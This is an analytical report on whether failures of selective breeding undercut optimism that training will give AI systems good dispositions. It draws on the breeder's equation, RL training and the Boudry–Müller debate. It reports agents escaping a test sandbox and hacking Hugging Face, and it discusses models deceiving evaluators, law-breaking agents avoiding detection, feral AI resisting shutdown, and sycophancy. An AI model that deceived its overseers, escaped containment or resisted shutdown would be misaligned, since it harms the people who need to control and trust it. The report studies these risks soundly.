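# Do failures of artificial selection in biology undercut optimism about trained AI dispositions?

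## Background: how breeding and AI training shape behaviour

Artificial selection is the practice of choosing which individuals reproduce, in order to change a trait over generations. People have used it to make cattle heavier, maize oilier and dogs friendlier. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do something comparable with language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. They decide which behaviour to reward, and the model comes to behave that way more often. Some writers are optimistic that AI systems will therefore turn out well-behaved, because people choose what to train for. But breeders have also produced animals that suffer because of how they were bred, and people have released organisms that nobody could later remove. How far those failures count against this optimism depends on how alike breeding and training are, and on which of the failures involved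 breeding.

This report is about dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, such as tameness in a dog or honesty in a model. A dog that is gentle only at home does not have the disposition its owner wanted.

### Artificial selection

Selection works wherever individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences, and some individuals leave more offspring than others. In the wild, survival and mating determine which individuals leave more. In artificial selection, a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but does not alter the animals themselves. For example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out at the end of the 1950s to produce tame silver foxes by picking the least aggressive ones as parents, and his colleagues continued the selection after his death. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human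 evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) describes low aggression towards keepers as the only trait the experimenters selected for.

Breeders understood artificial selection well before Charles Darwin wrote about it. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, trace the German term for it to Christian Carl André, who proposed it in 1812 among the sheep breeders of Moravia. Darwin added a distinction between methodical and unconscious selection. In methodical selection, the breeder has a goal, such as a pigeon with a particular tail, and chooses parents to reach it. In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from the animals they like best, and this changes the breed without their meaning to. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, quotes an example from Darwin's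 *Origin of Species* about a man who keeps pointers. He gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. Darwin thought that over centuries, owners like him would transform the breed without any of them intending to.

Darwin considered unconscious selection more important than deliberate selection. One reason, on Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues' reading, is that people who keep an animal for one feature also keep its other traits, useful or not. Unconscious selection was probably common in the history of farming, although scholars still disagree about how common. According to *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, a 2025 review, arguments for deliberate breeding in prehistory stayed prominent among archaeologists until about 2009 and have since become less so.

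Scholars use "domestication" in several senses. Del Savio and Mameli discuss one that counts the house mouse as domesticated merely because it adapted to living in human settlements. A narrower sense, in which a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, is the useful one for questions of control. An animal domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous, as a fighting bull is.

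### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict roughly how far a trait will move in one generation. The formula is

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the trait's average in the chosen parents and its average in the whole population they came from. The response, R, is the difference between the next generation's average and that same population average. The narrow-sense heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on to offspring in a simple additive way, and it runs from 0 to 1. The exponent is a historical convention, and h² is the heritability itself, so no squaring is needed.

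Offspring keep only a fraction of their parents' lead over the average because parents stand out partly through luck. A maize plant may be oily because of its genes or because it grew in a good corner of the field, and its seeds inherit only the genes.

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter of an open genetics textbook, includes an exercise that uses data from a field experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the maize kernels in one population averaged 4.78% oil. The breeders chose 24 individuals that averaged 5.2%, so S was 0.42 percentage points. The offspring averaged 5.1%, so R was 0.32 percentage points. Dividing R by S gives a heritability of about 0.76. Using that figure, a breeder would predict that parents half a percentage point above the new average of 5.1% will have offspring averaging about 5.48%.

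Small steps like this add up. The high-oil line went from 4.7% oil in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, far outside the range of the plants the breeders began with. That is about 0.16 points a year, half the size of the step in the exercise, so a century of change can't be extrapolated from one generation. A parallel line selected for low oil fell at first, then levelled off close to zero because there was no more oil to remove.

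Low heritability can also limit the response to selection. Walsh (2016) points out in lecture notes that if heritability is close to zero, even very strict selection of parents changes almost nothing. If all the differences in oil content had come from the soil, the Illinois breeders could have selected the oiliest plants for a hundred years without changing the maize's oil content.

The textbook also rewrites the equation as R = V_A β, where V_A is the heritable part of the variance and β measures how steeply reproductive success rises with the trait. The response is the usable variation multiplied by the strength of the preference. The same structure appears in AI training. Both forms of the equation track only the trait the breeder is selecting for. They leave out the correlated response, a change in an unselected trait that occurs because offspring inherit it together with the selected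 one.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

Psychologists noticed that selection can act on behaviour within a single life. Edward Thorndike shut cats in a puzzle box and gave them fish when they got out. The movements that opened the latch became more frequent and the useless ones faded, with no sign of sudden insight. B. F. Skinner later called this selection by reinforcement, and Wasserman treats it as a second selective process alongside Darwin's. Reinforcement learning, the last of the main stages in training a language model, takes its name and basic idea from this work.

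A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which turn a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts these numbers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process in detail for Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters. Beam is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter it.

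Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a large body of text, 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's case. Each time a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right token a little more probable. A model that can predict the writing of honest people and swindlers can also write like either. Developers influence dispositions at this stage mainly through their choice of text.

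Next, the developer collects demonstrations of good conduct, such as a helpful answer or a refusal of a dangerous request, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The model is still trained to predict text, but the set of texts is far smaller and more deliberately chosen.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version Reflection used, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or another model that applies a written standard. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely. Reflection's run produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Each adjustment is tiny, and the accumulated change can be surprisingly simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning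 Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the single strongest direction in the matrix of parameter changes was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

So selection in this stage acts on the range of answers one model might give. If every answer in a group earns the same score, the algorithm has nothing to select, just as a breeder cannot select among identical plants. Reflection had this problem when it tried to train Beam to admit ignorance. The model hardly ever declined to answer a factual question, so there was almost nothing to reward. The developers first fine-tuned it on a set in which about two thirds of the examples were refusals to guess. They then began to reward the behaviour, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On this scale, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more likely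 to be right than wrong.

The result looks like at least a modest disposition. Longer reasoning tends to lead models to wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, Beam gave wrong answers at a high reasoning setting to 41% of the test questions it declined at a low one. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Its tendency to decline had become steadier across settings, though the test included only short factual questions.

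Reflection AI borrowed from population genetics to forecast such changes. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's answers, and the answers that show it earn rewards g standard deviations above the alternatives. The log-odds L of the behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio between answers with it and answers without it) then change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe and t counts the training steps. The term π(1 − π) is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. On the log-odds scale, then, this has the same build as R = V_A β: variation multiplied by advantage. A behaviour present in half the answers moves about 25 times as fast as one present in 1% of them, given the same advantage, and a behaviour that the reward neither favours nor penalises stays where fine-tuning left it.

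With the constant fitted on one run, a companion equation for the reward itself predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. That is good for so simple a model, but it leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) took a different approach and derived the Price equation, a general rule for how selection changes the average of any trait, for reinforcement learning. Breeding and this stage of training therefore share some of the same mathematics.

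Earlier stages of training also matter a good deal, because reward acts on tendencies the model already has. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the research group Geodesic calls the tendencies a model brings into reinforcement learning (RL) the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" and describes a rich-get-richer effect.

The Illinois maize breeders could directly measure the trait they wanted, which was oil. A developer who wants honesty has to score answers by how honest they look to a grader. That score is a proxy, meaning something measured and selected in place of what the selector wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study of an OpenAI model, describes reinforcement learning as continuously optimising for outputs "that a grader scores highly".

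### Which models people keep and build on

Selection continues after training ends. A developer produces many candidate versions of a model, tests them, releases a few and discards the others. Customers move to the products they prefer, and companies soon retire models that lose their users. Regulators can delay or forbid a release. Whatever survives becomes the starting point for the next model, so these decisions shape models much as a breeder's choice of parents shapes animals.

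Some of this selection is methodical, as when a company holds back a version that fails a safety test, but a lot of it is closer to Darwin's example of the pointers. Customers who switch to a chatbot with a more pleasant manner don't intend to shape future chatbots, but if enough of them switch and the developer builds on the favourite, that manner spreads.

A model and everything descended from it form a lineage. One model can descend from another through fine-tuning, which trains an existing model's parameters further, or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Beam's ancestry is tangled in a way no mammal's is. Reflection often took examples for fine-tuning from older versions of Beam, including the examples that taught the model to decline to guess. For work with long documents, it had another open-weight model write the examples and kept the best-scoring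 ones. It also trained two specialist "teachers", one for practical tasks and one for conduct, and merged them into the final model by a form of distillation.

Mammals do not inherit what their parents learned. If a dog learns not to bite, its puppies are not born knowing this, whereas every copy of a fine-tuned model carries the fine-tuning. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that future AI systems that evolve could likewise inherit acquired traits, and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. This would help developers pass on good traits, but bad traits would be inherited just as easily.

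How much control people have over a lineage varies. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and that control erodes. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is near the breeder end. The developer of an open-weight model has given up part of that control, since strangers decide how many copies exist and what to train them for next. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even the breeder scenario gives no guarantee, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures before release.

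### Three kinds of biological failure

Lists of breeding and release gone wrong tend to group very different events together. The events differ in whether people had selectively bred the organism at all, and in whether the harm came from its traits or from its getting loose.

Selective breeding sometimes produces a harmful trait along with the desired one. Poultry breeders, who controlled reproduction in every generation, selected chickens for rapid growth and got it, but the birds' legs had trouble carrying them. Such cases bear directly on trained AI dispositions, because a developer who rewards a behaviour may also get a harmful disposition along with it.

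In other cases a bred organism escapes. Feral pigs descend from farm pigs but reproduce outside human control. The breeding may have gone exactly as the farmer wished, with only the containment failing. Such escapes are relevant to recall, which requires retrieving or disabling the copies already released as well as stopping further supply, because escaped pigs keep reproducing. They can provide only indirect evidence about dispositions, and only if natural selection in the wild reverses the traits that breeders selected for. The closest AI parallel is someone downloading an open-weight model and training away its good behaviour.

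Some organisms were released deliberately but never selectively bred, such as the cane toad, which Australian authorities introduced to eat beetles in sugar fields. The toads' spread is evidence about how hard it is to recall an organism that multiplies, but not about whether selection can produce a harmless animal, because no one had selected the toads for any trait.

The well-known escape of African honeybees from a breeding programme in Brazil in the 1950s provides evidence about containment and recall, but very little about how selection affects temperament. The bees inherited their fierce defence of the nest from their African ancestors, and the swarms escaped before the programme had bred it out.

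## What the optimists claim about bred and trained dispositions

The case for optimism took its present form as a reply to a pessimistic paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argued that people will have less say over the character of future AI systems than they expect, because competition between companies and between states will largely determine it. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

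The first premise relies on the usual conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction), as the biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970. None of these conditions requires DNA. AI development seems to meet them, because AI systems differ from one another, developers carry features of old systems into new ones, and some systems gain far more users and imitators than others.

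A fictional case in the same paper shows how AI agents could become selfish. One company instructs its agent never to break the law. A less responsible company instructs its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and a few things more, so in some situations it will earn more, and competitors will copy it even if no company wants a criminal AI. Building an altruistic system does not solve the problem, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete it. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass quickly, perhaps several within minutes, so selection would not need the centuries it often takes in biology.

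### Why it matters who does the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions are too easy to meet. Dog breeding and natural selection in the wild both meet them, yet they produce very different animals, and the evidence that selection leads to selfishness comes from the wild. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory but think the difference matters enormously for predicting what sort of AI will result.

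They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to describe how closely a process resembles evolution in the wild. Each evolving population has a position in this space along several dimensions, so a process can be more or less Darwinian. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smoothly success changes with small changes in the organism, since a population can improve step by step only if small changes make small differences. Others are how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident, and whether specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing. Wild animals score high on all of these. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but do not mutate, so selection has no new variation to act on.

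AI development differs from the evolution of wild animals in several ways. Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, whereas AI companies borrow from competitors and from older systems that are not direct ancestors. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small variations. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers direct it both when they propose variants whose effects they partly understand and when they decide which variants to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more, because even if every variant arose at random, a person choosing among them would still determine which traits spread.

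Only this last dimension gives a reason to expect well-behaved systems. Borrowing and redesign make AI development less like evolution in the wild, but they would help a bad trait spread as easily as a good one.

Dogs are the main example of directed selection. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness, low aggression and obedience. They often kill a dog that attacks a person, or at least don't breed it, so dogs that are aggressive towards humans leave fewer descendants. This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and it produces roughly the opposite of selfishness. Some people bred fighting dogs instead, which Boudry and Friederich take as confirmation that the result depends on what the breeder wants.

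They argue that AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people control their reproduction. People decide which systems to develop, test and release; GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers will presumably try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts them at a disadvantage. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom they quote, expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply.

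Market competition need not undo this, as long as somebody punishes recklessness. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under commercial pressure and regulation.

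The airline comparison works less well for the law-breaking agent. Customers have good reason to avoid a careless airline because a crash would kill them. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught makes money for its customer and harms someone else. Customers would not punish that, so the task would fall to regulators and courts, which can only punish what they detect. Boudry and Friederich list two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than reactors. AI has so many uses that nobody can list the ways it might fail, and engineers do not understand its inner workings as they understand a cooling system. They reply that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage.

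That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it shows how narrow their conclusion is. They say that nobody has made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish, dominance-seeking AI. They deliberately leave aside deception that appears without a gradual build-up over generations, and instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources because both help with the goal. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument and still expect trained AI to behave badly for some other reason.

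### Retrievers, chimpanzees and training

The conclusion of these arguments depends largely on which animal is chosen for comparison. Pessimists have compared advanced AI to a chimpanzee or a lion brought into human life. An optimist can answer with a golden retriever. Researchers do not generally breed chimpanzees for friendliness, whereas developers do select AI systems for good conduct, so the retriever is the closer match in the respect that matters most. But the retriever is a hand-picked example too, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of the world's species, and each took a long time.

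A more careful version of the comparison looks at gradient descent, the training method that makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists, compare it with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, but humans invented contraception. By analogy, a model trained towards some target may not end up caring about it.

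Optimists answer that selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce based on their behaviour and arranges the surroundings they live in, much as a developer chooses the text, the tasks and the grading. Breeders wanted dogs that behave well around people, and by that standard many breeds are a success. Dogs don't try to maximise their number of descendants, but this isn't a failure of breeding, because no breeder wanted them to. Training may even be more precise than breeding, because gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters directly, while a breeder can only choose among the animals that are born.

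If animals and models adapt to the particular conditions in which people select them, their behaviour in those conditions is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. This limits what the good behaviour of dogs can prove, because dogs have been gentle with owners who are cleverer than they are and who control the food. No breeder has been able to observe how a dog would behave if it were cleverer than its owner and controlled the food.

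### What the optimists concede

Boudry and Friederich are more cautious than some uses of their argument suggest. They write that "domesticated" does not mean safe. If an army selected AI systems for lethality, the systems would still be domesticated, because the army would fully control their reproduction. The American Bully XL, a dog that people bred for aggression, can be dangerous even to its owner.

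They also concede that breeding has sometimes caused harm that breeders did not intend. Some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders knew roughly how traits pass from parent to offspring, but for most of history they did not know the molecular basis, so breeding always carried some risk of unexpected harm. On this account, developers who cannot read their models' inner workings are returning to an earlier and more primitive stage of engineering.

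The poisonous potato is the most damaging of these concessions, because the breeders had control and meant well. Boudry and Friederich bring it up while discussing whether opaque systems make selection "blind", and they conclude that selection does not become blind in the way that favours selfishness. This seems correct, but the potato was poisonous without being selfish, and someone who wants to know whether trained AI will be safe has to worry about harmful traits of any kind, including selfishness.

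Boudry and Friederich make a last concession about feral AI, which would copy itself outside human control. They would expect roughly what Hendrycks expects, including resistance to being switched off, if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations. They cannot rule out that a rogue actor will start such a competition on purpose or that someone will start one by mistake.

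### The exchange of 2026

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, when Müller and colleagues published their warning about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their breeder scenario corresponds to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and their ecosystem scenario to going feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered Müller and colleagues' objections one by one, and the journal printed a condensed version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. A reply and a further essay by Boudry followed.

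The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that the three scientists accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely. Boudry would probably ban self-replicating agents outright, and he thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. The two sides disagree about how near that is and how reassuring the breeder scenario is in the meantime.

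Experiments with digital organisms show what the ecosystem scenario can produce. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations without human oversight. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of the parasites. Müller and colleagues think that some current AI research is moving closer to these conditions. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is worth keeping.

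Boudry replies that people set the tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's scores on two sets of programming problems largely determine how much it reproduces, and people chose both sets. He is right that this makes the system a breeder scenario. But a benchmark score is a proxy for good programming, so the winning agents may lack the qualities people hoped to select for.

#### Control of copying

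The first objection to the domestication argument is that it rests on an assumption of central control. When a company publishes an open-weight model, people can easily copy and alter it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. In the passage Boudry quotes, the three scientists say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry answers that husbandry was rarely centralised. Thousands of breeders, each making their own and often unconscious choices, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. This account holds up well as history and fits Darwin's view of unconscious selection, but it is less convincing as reassurance. If most domestication happened the way Darwin described for pointers, then human selectors often get results that no human chose.

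It is also unclear how to tell when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to govern with until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not only whether the model itself is capable or deceptive. Without something like this, the two sides can classify the same open-weight model differently.

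#### Selectors with different aims

Selection also continues after a developer has finished its work on a model. The developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues argue that these later stages can bring back selfish traits that the developer had removed.

Boudry still counts training a model to attack computers as breeding, because the trainer wants it to attack computers, just as tobacco companies wanted cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes this sort of harm to human intentions and thinks calling the product selfish adds nothing to the explanation. Dog breeders selected for many different traits, and he thinks that having many selectors with different aims likewise makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

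This defends the claim that AI is domesticated but makes the claim much less reassuring. If addictive cigarettes are an example of human control, then human control is compatible with a great deal of harm. Variety protects people only against every system being dangerous. A population of mostly gentle dogs can include some fighting dogs, and how much that matters depends on how much damage the worst of them can do.

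#### Selection for intelligence

The most original objection is that breeders and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal and plant breeders have selected for traits that do not affect people's ability to control the organism's reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no harder to fence in. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode the advantage that lets people stay in control. A commentary on the paper, *Evolving AI* (2026), adds that humanity has never bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans, so breeding provides no precedent for AI that surpasses human intelligence.

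The contrast with breeding is too simple. People did select dogs for how easy they are to control, which is why Boudry and Friederich use them as an example. The same institute also says that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated animals more controllable. Developers could in principle likewise select for both obedience and ability. Whether this works depends on how the two are related. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between utility and controllability, in which case increasing one would tend to reduce the other.

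Boudry uses chess programs to argue that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate with it. Programmers have spent decades making these programs stronger, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control than they were. He argues that a wish to dominate has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example refutes the idea that more ability always means less control, but it is much less useful as a guide to current AI. In their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and point out that the program has no conception of what it is or how it came to be. They expect developers to build systems that do have such a conception, since these will be more powerful. A chess program does nothing but play chess because it can represent nothing else, a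 limit that does not apply to an agent that writes code and uses the internet.

A reader commenting on Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commenter argued that the agents needed no malice or ego to do this, only great competence at their task. This is largely compatible with Boudry's view of AI motives, but it undermines the inference that AIs with harmless motives will be easy to control.

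He also omits a third possible origin for a bad trait. A trait can spread as a correlated response, because it is linked to something people do select for. This requires neither programming nor blind selection. Whether obedience and ability are linked in this way is an empirical question that evidence from chess programs cannot settle.

#### Judging by outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues doubt even the breeder scenario because tests of outward behaviour tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one situation out of a million, and its developer tests it in 10,000 random situations. The tests have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. If people then use the model a billion times in similar situations, they should expect about a thousand disasters. Skilled testers do better because they look where they expect trouble, but the failures they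 did not think of remain about as hard to find as in this example.

Boudry concedes the point and says that it was true of all breeding until recently. For millennia, breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. This is true, and the dogs mostly turned out well. But a rare fault in a dog affects one household at a time, and the owner can respond before the dog has many descendants. This precedent is reassuring about AI only if people can catch a model's rare faults as early and with as little harm.

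#### Deception

The problem of outward behaviour gets worse if a system behaves well only while someone is judging it. The three scientists wrote that language models are already competent at deception under ordinary safety measures. Boudry and Friederich had considered a related scenario where an AI works out how people select AIs and hides its selfish motives. They thought the argument might be circular, because an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them.

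Boudry doubts that current models deceive in the full sense. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text when it fits the story, just as they produce declarations of love in a romance. In the later essay he adds that a moth's misleading wing pattern serves its genes, which spread when the deception works. A deployed model gains no such benefit, he argues, because nothing about its future copies depends on fooling anyone.

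This may settle what to call the behaviour, but it matters less to someone who has to rely on the model. A model that regularly misleads people has a bad disposition whether or not it has a motive. Müller and colleagues take much the same view, replying that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training.

The claim about stakes is also doubtful during training and selection. Developers keep the versions that do well in tests, so a version that passes by deception is more likely to be used to build the next model. Boudry argues that selection instead works against deception, because laboratories respond to it by retraining the model and selecting against it in later releases. He cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and calls this "domestication working as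 advertised".

Retraining of this kind acts on the deception that people notice. In their original paper, the three scientists compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. If a test catches only clumsy deception, selecting on it leaves subtler deception in place. Scores would therefore improve whether models were becoming more honest or just better at passing the test. To tell which, researchers need evidence that the selectors did not use to choose the model.

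#### How much caution

The reply in *PNAS* also appeals to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He acknowledges that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the principle, makes an exception for dangers that are both catastrophic and irreversible. How far the exception applies to AI depends partly on whether people could reverse a bad release, which neither side examines in much detail.

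### Three claims that evidence can test

The argument that AI systems will behave well because people select them combines at least three claims. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and different biological cases bear on each.

The first claim is that selectors get the disposition they select for. The gentleness of dogs supports it. Cases would count against it if breeders controlled reproduction and got the trait they wanted along with a harmful one, or if they selected for a proxy and missed the trait they wanted. The equivalent experiment in AI is to reward one behaviour and check whether others change. Boudry's remark that the pressure for helpful, cooperative AI has made models sycophantic is a small piece of evidence against the claim. A model that flatters its users has learned to please them, which is close to being helpful but not the same.

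Optimists also claim that the disposition persists when conditions change. Breeders select animals on farms and in homes, and developers train models on a limited set of tasks, but the animals and models may later face different conditions. One reader of Boudry's essay argued that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they carry the genes that people selected. An AI that escaped human control might stay docile in the same way. To test this claim, one would study bred animals that have lived outside human control for many generations, and models in unfamiliar situations or after people other than their developers have retrained them.

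The remaining claim is that people can correct mistakes after release. A breeder can stop breeding from a bad line, and a developer can train a better model, but neither step removes the animals or copies already released. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, acknowledges that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Boudry expects feral AI to be very hard to eradicate too. He hopes that defenders, helped by well-behaved AI, would keep it in check, as they have done with computer viruses for decades. That would limit the damage without removing the released copies, and the relevant evidence comes from attempts to retrieve or eliminate something after its release.

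The third claim determines how much the optimists need the first two to be true. A developer who could reliably disable every copy of a faulty model could tolerate getting its disposition wrong occasionally and try again. If copies are impossible to retrieve, the disposition has to be right before release and stay right in untested conditions.

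## When breeding delivers the chosen trait and a harmful one with it

Farm animal breeding has long tested whether selectors get the disposition they select for. Breeders have controlled which chickens and cows reproduce for many generations, and the chosen trait has usually changed in the direction they wanted. When breeding caused harm, it was mostly in a trait that nobody had selected for or was measuring. One formula explains much of this pattern.

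### How selecting one trait changes another

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, drew on more than a hundred publications about what happened to other traits when breeders pushed up production in poultry, pigs and dairy cows. They use the standard textbook formula for a correlated response:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

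Here X is the trait the breeder selects, Y is another trait, and CR is the change in Y's average per generation. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents' average for X exceeds the population's, in standard deviations. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation, r_G, runs from −1 to 1 and measures the extent to which genes that raise X also raise Y. The last term, σ_Y, is the standard deviation of Y among the animals.

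Suppose a breeder keeps the top 10% of animals for growth, which makes i about 1.755. Let growth be X and leg weakness be Y, with h_X = 0.6, h_Y = 0.5, r_G = 0.4 and σ_Y = 10 points on a weakness scale. The correlated response is then 1.755 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, or about 2.1 points a generation. If nothing else changes, leg weakness rises by one standard deviation in about five generations. Growth improves three times as fast, by 0.63 of its own standard deviation each generation, so the programme looks very successful to the breeder.

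When the average score rises by one standard deviation, most of the harm occurs at the extreme. If scores follow a bell curve and only animals more than two standard deviations above the original average go lame, the rise increases the share of lame animals from about 2% to about 16%.

The sign of r_G determines whether the side effect is welcome or harmful, and r_G may differ from zero for two reasons. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects both traits. The other is linkage, in which separate genes sit close together on a chromosome, so they tend to be inherited together. Breeders can eventually separate linked genes because chromosomes exchange segments between generations, but this exchange cannot separate two effects of the same gene.

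Breeders cannot simply look at their animals to see whether two traits have a genetic correlation. The correlation they observe, r_P, also includes the effects of shared conditions such as food and housing:

r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + e_X · e_Y · r_E

Each e is the square root of one minus the heritability, and r_E is the correlation due to the environment. In the example, genes contribute 0.12 to the observed correlation. If better-fed animals tend to grow faster and have stronger legs, r_E is negative, and a value of −0.17 is enough to cancel the genetic contribution. The breeder would then see no correlation between growth and leg weakness in the herd, but selecting for growth would still produce weaker legs.

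Even direct estimates of r_G are imprecise, and its value differs between populations because it depends on how common each gene variant is. So the formula is more useful for explaining a side effect afterwards than for forecasting its size.

Rauw and colleagues favour resource allocation theory as a more general explanation for why so many of these correlations are unfavourable. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and what it uses for growth or milk is unavailable for fighting infection or coping with heat. Breeders who select for production alone favour animals that divert resources to production, and the traits missing from the breeding goal are likely to lose resources first. Such an animal may do well on a good farm but badly on a poor one. For example, high-yielding Western dairy breeds cannot stay both high-yielding and healthy in the tropics, where they face heat, disease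 and poorer feed.

This doesn't make harm inevitable. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* cites dairy cows and rabbits in which high production came without the expected damage. Better feed can give an animal more resources to draw on, and breeders can also select for animals that acquire more.

### Meat birds bred for growth

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are the clearest case in the review. They gained about 10 grams a day in 1960 and 45 grams a day in 1996, and genetic selection accounts for roughly 85 to 90% of the increase in body weight. Breeders had selected intensely, over short generations, and almost entirely for weight at a given age.

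One experiment compared a commercial strain from 1991 with a line that researchers had bred at random since 1957. By six weeks of age, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the randomly bred birds. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage defect in the leg, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two strains came from different original populations, so some of the gap may predate the selection, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to ancestry alone.

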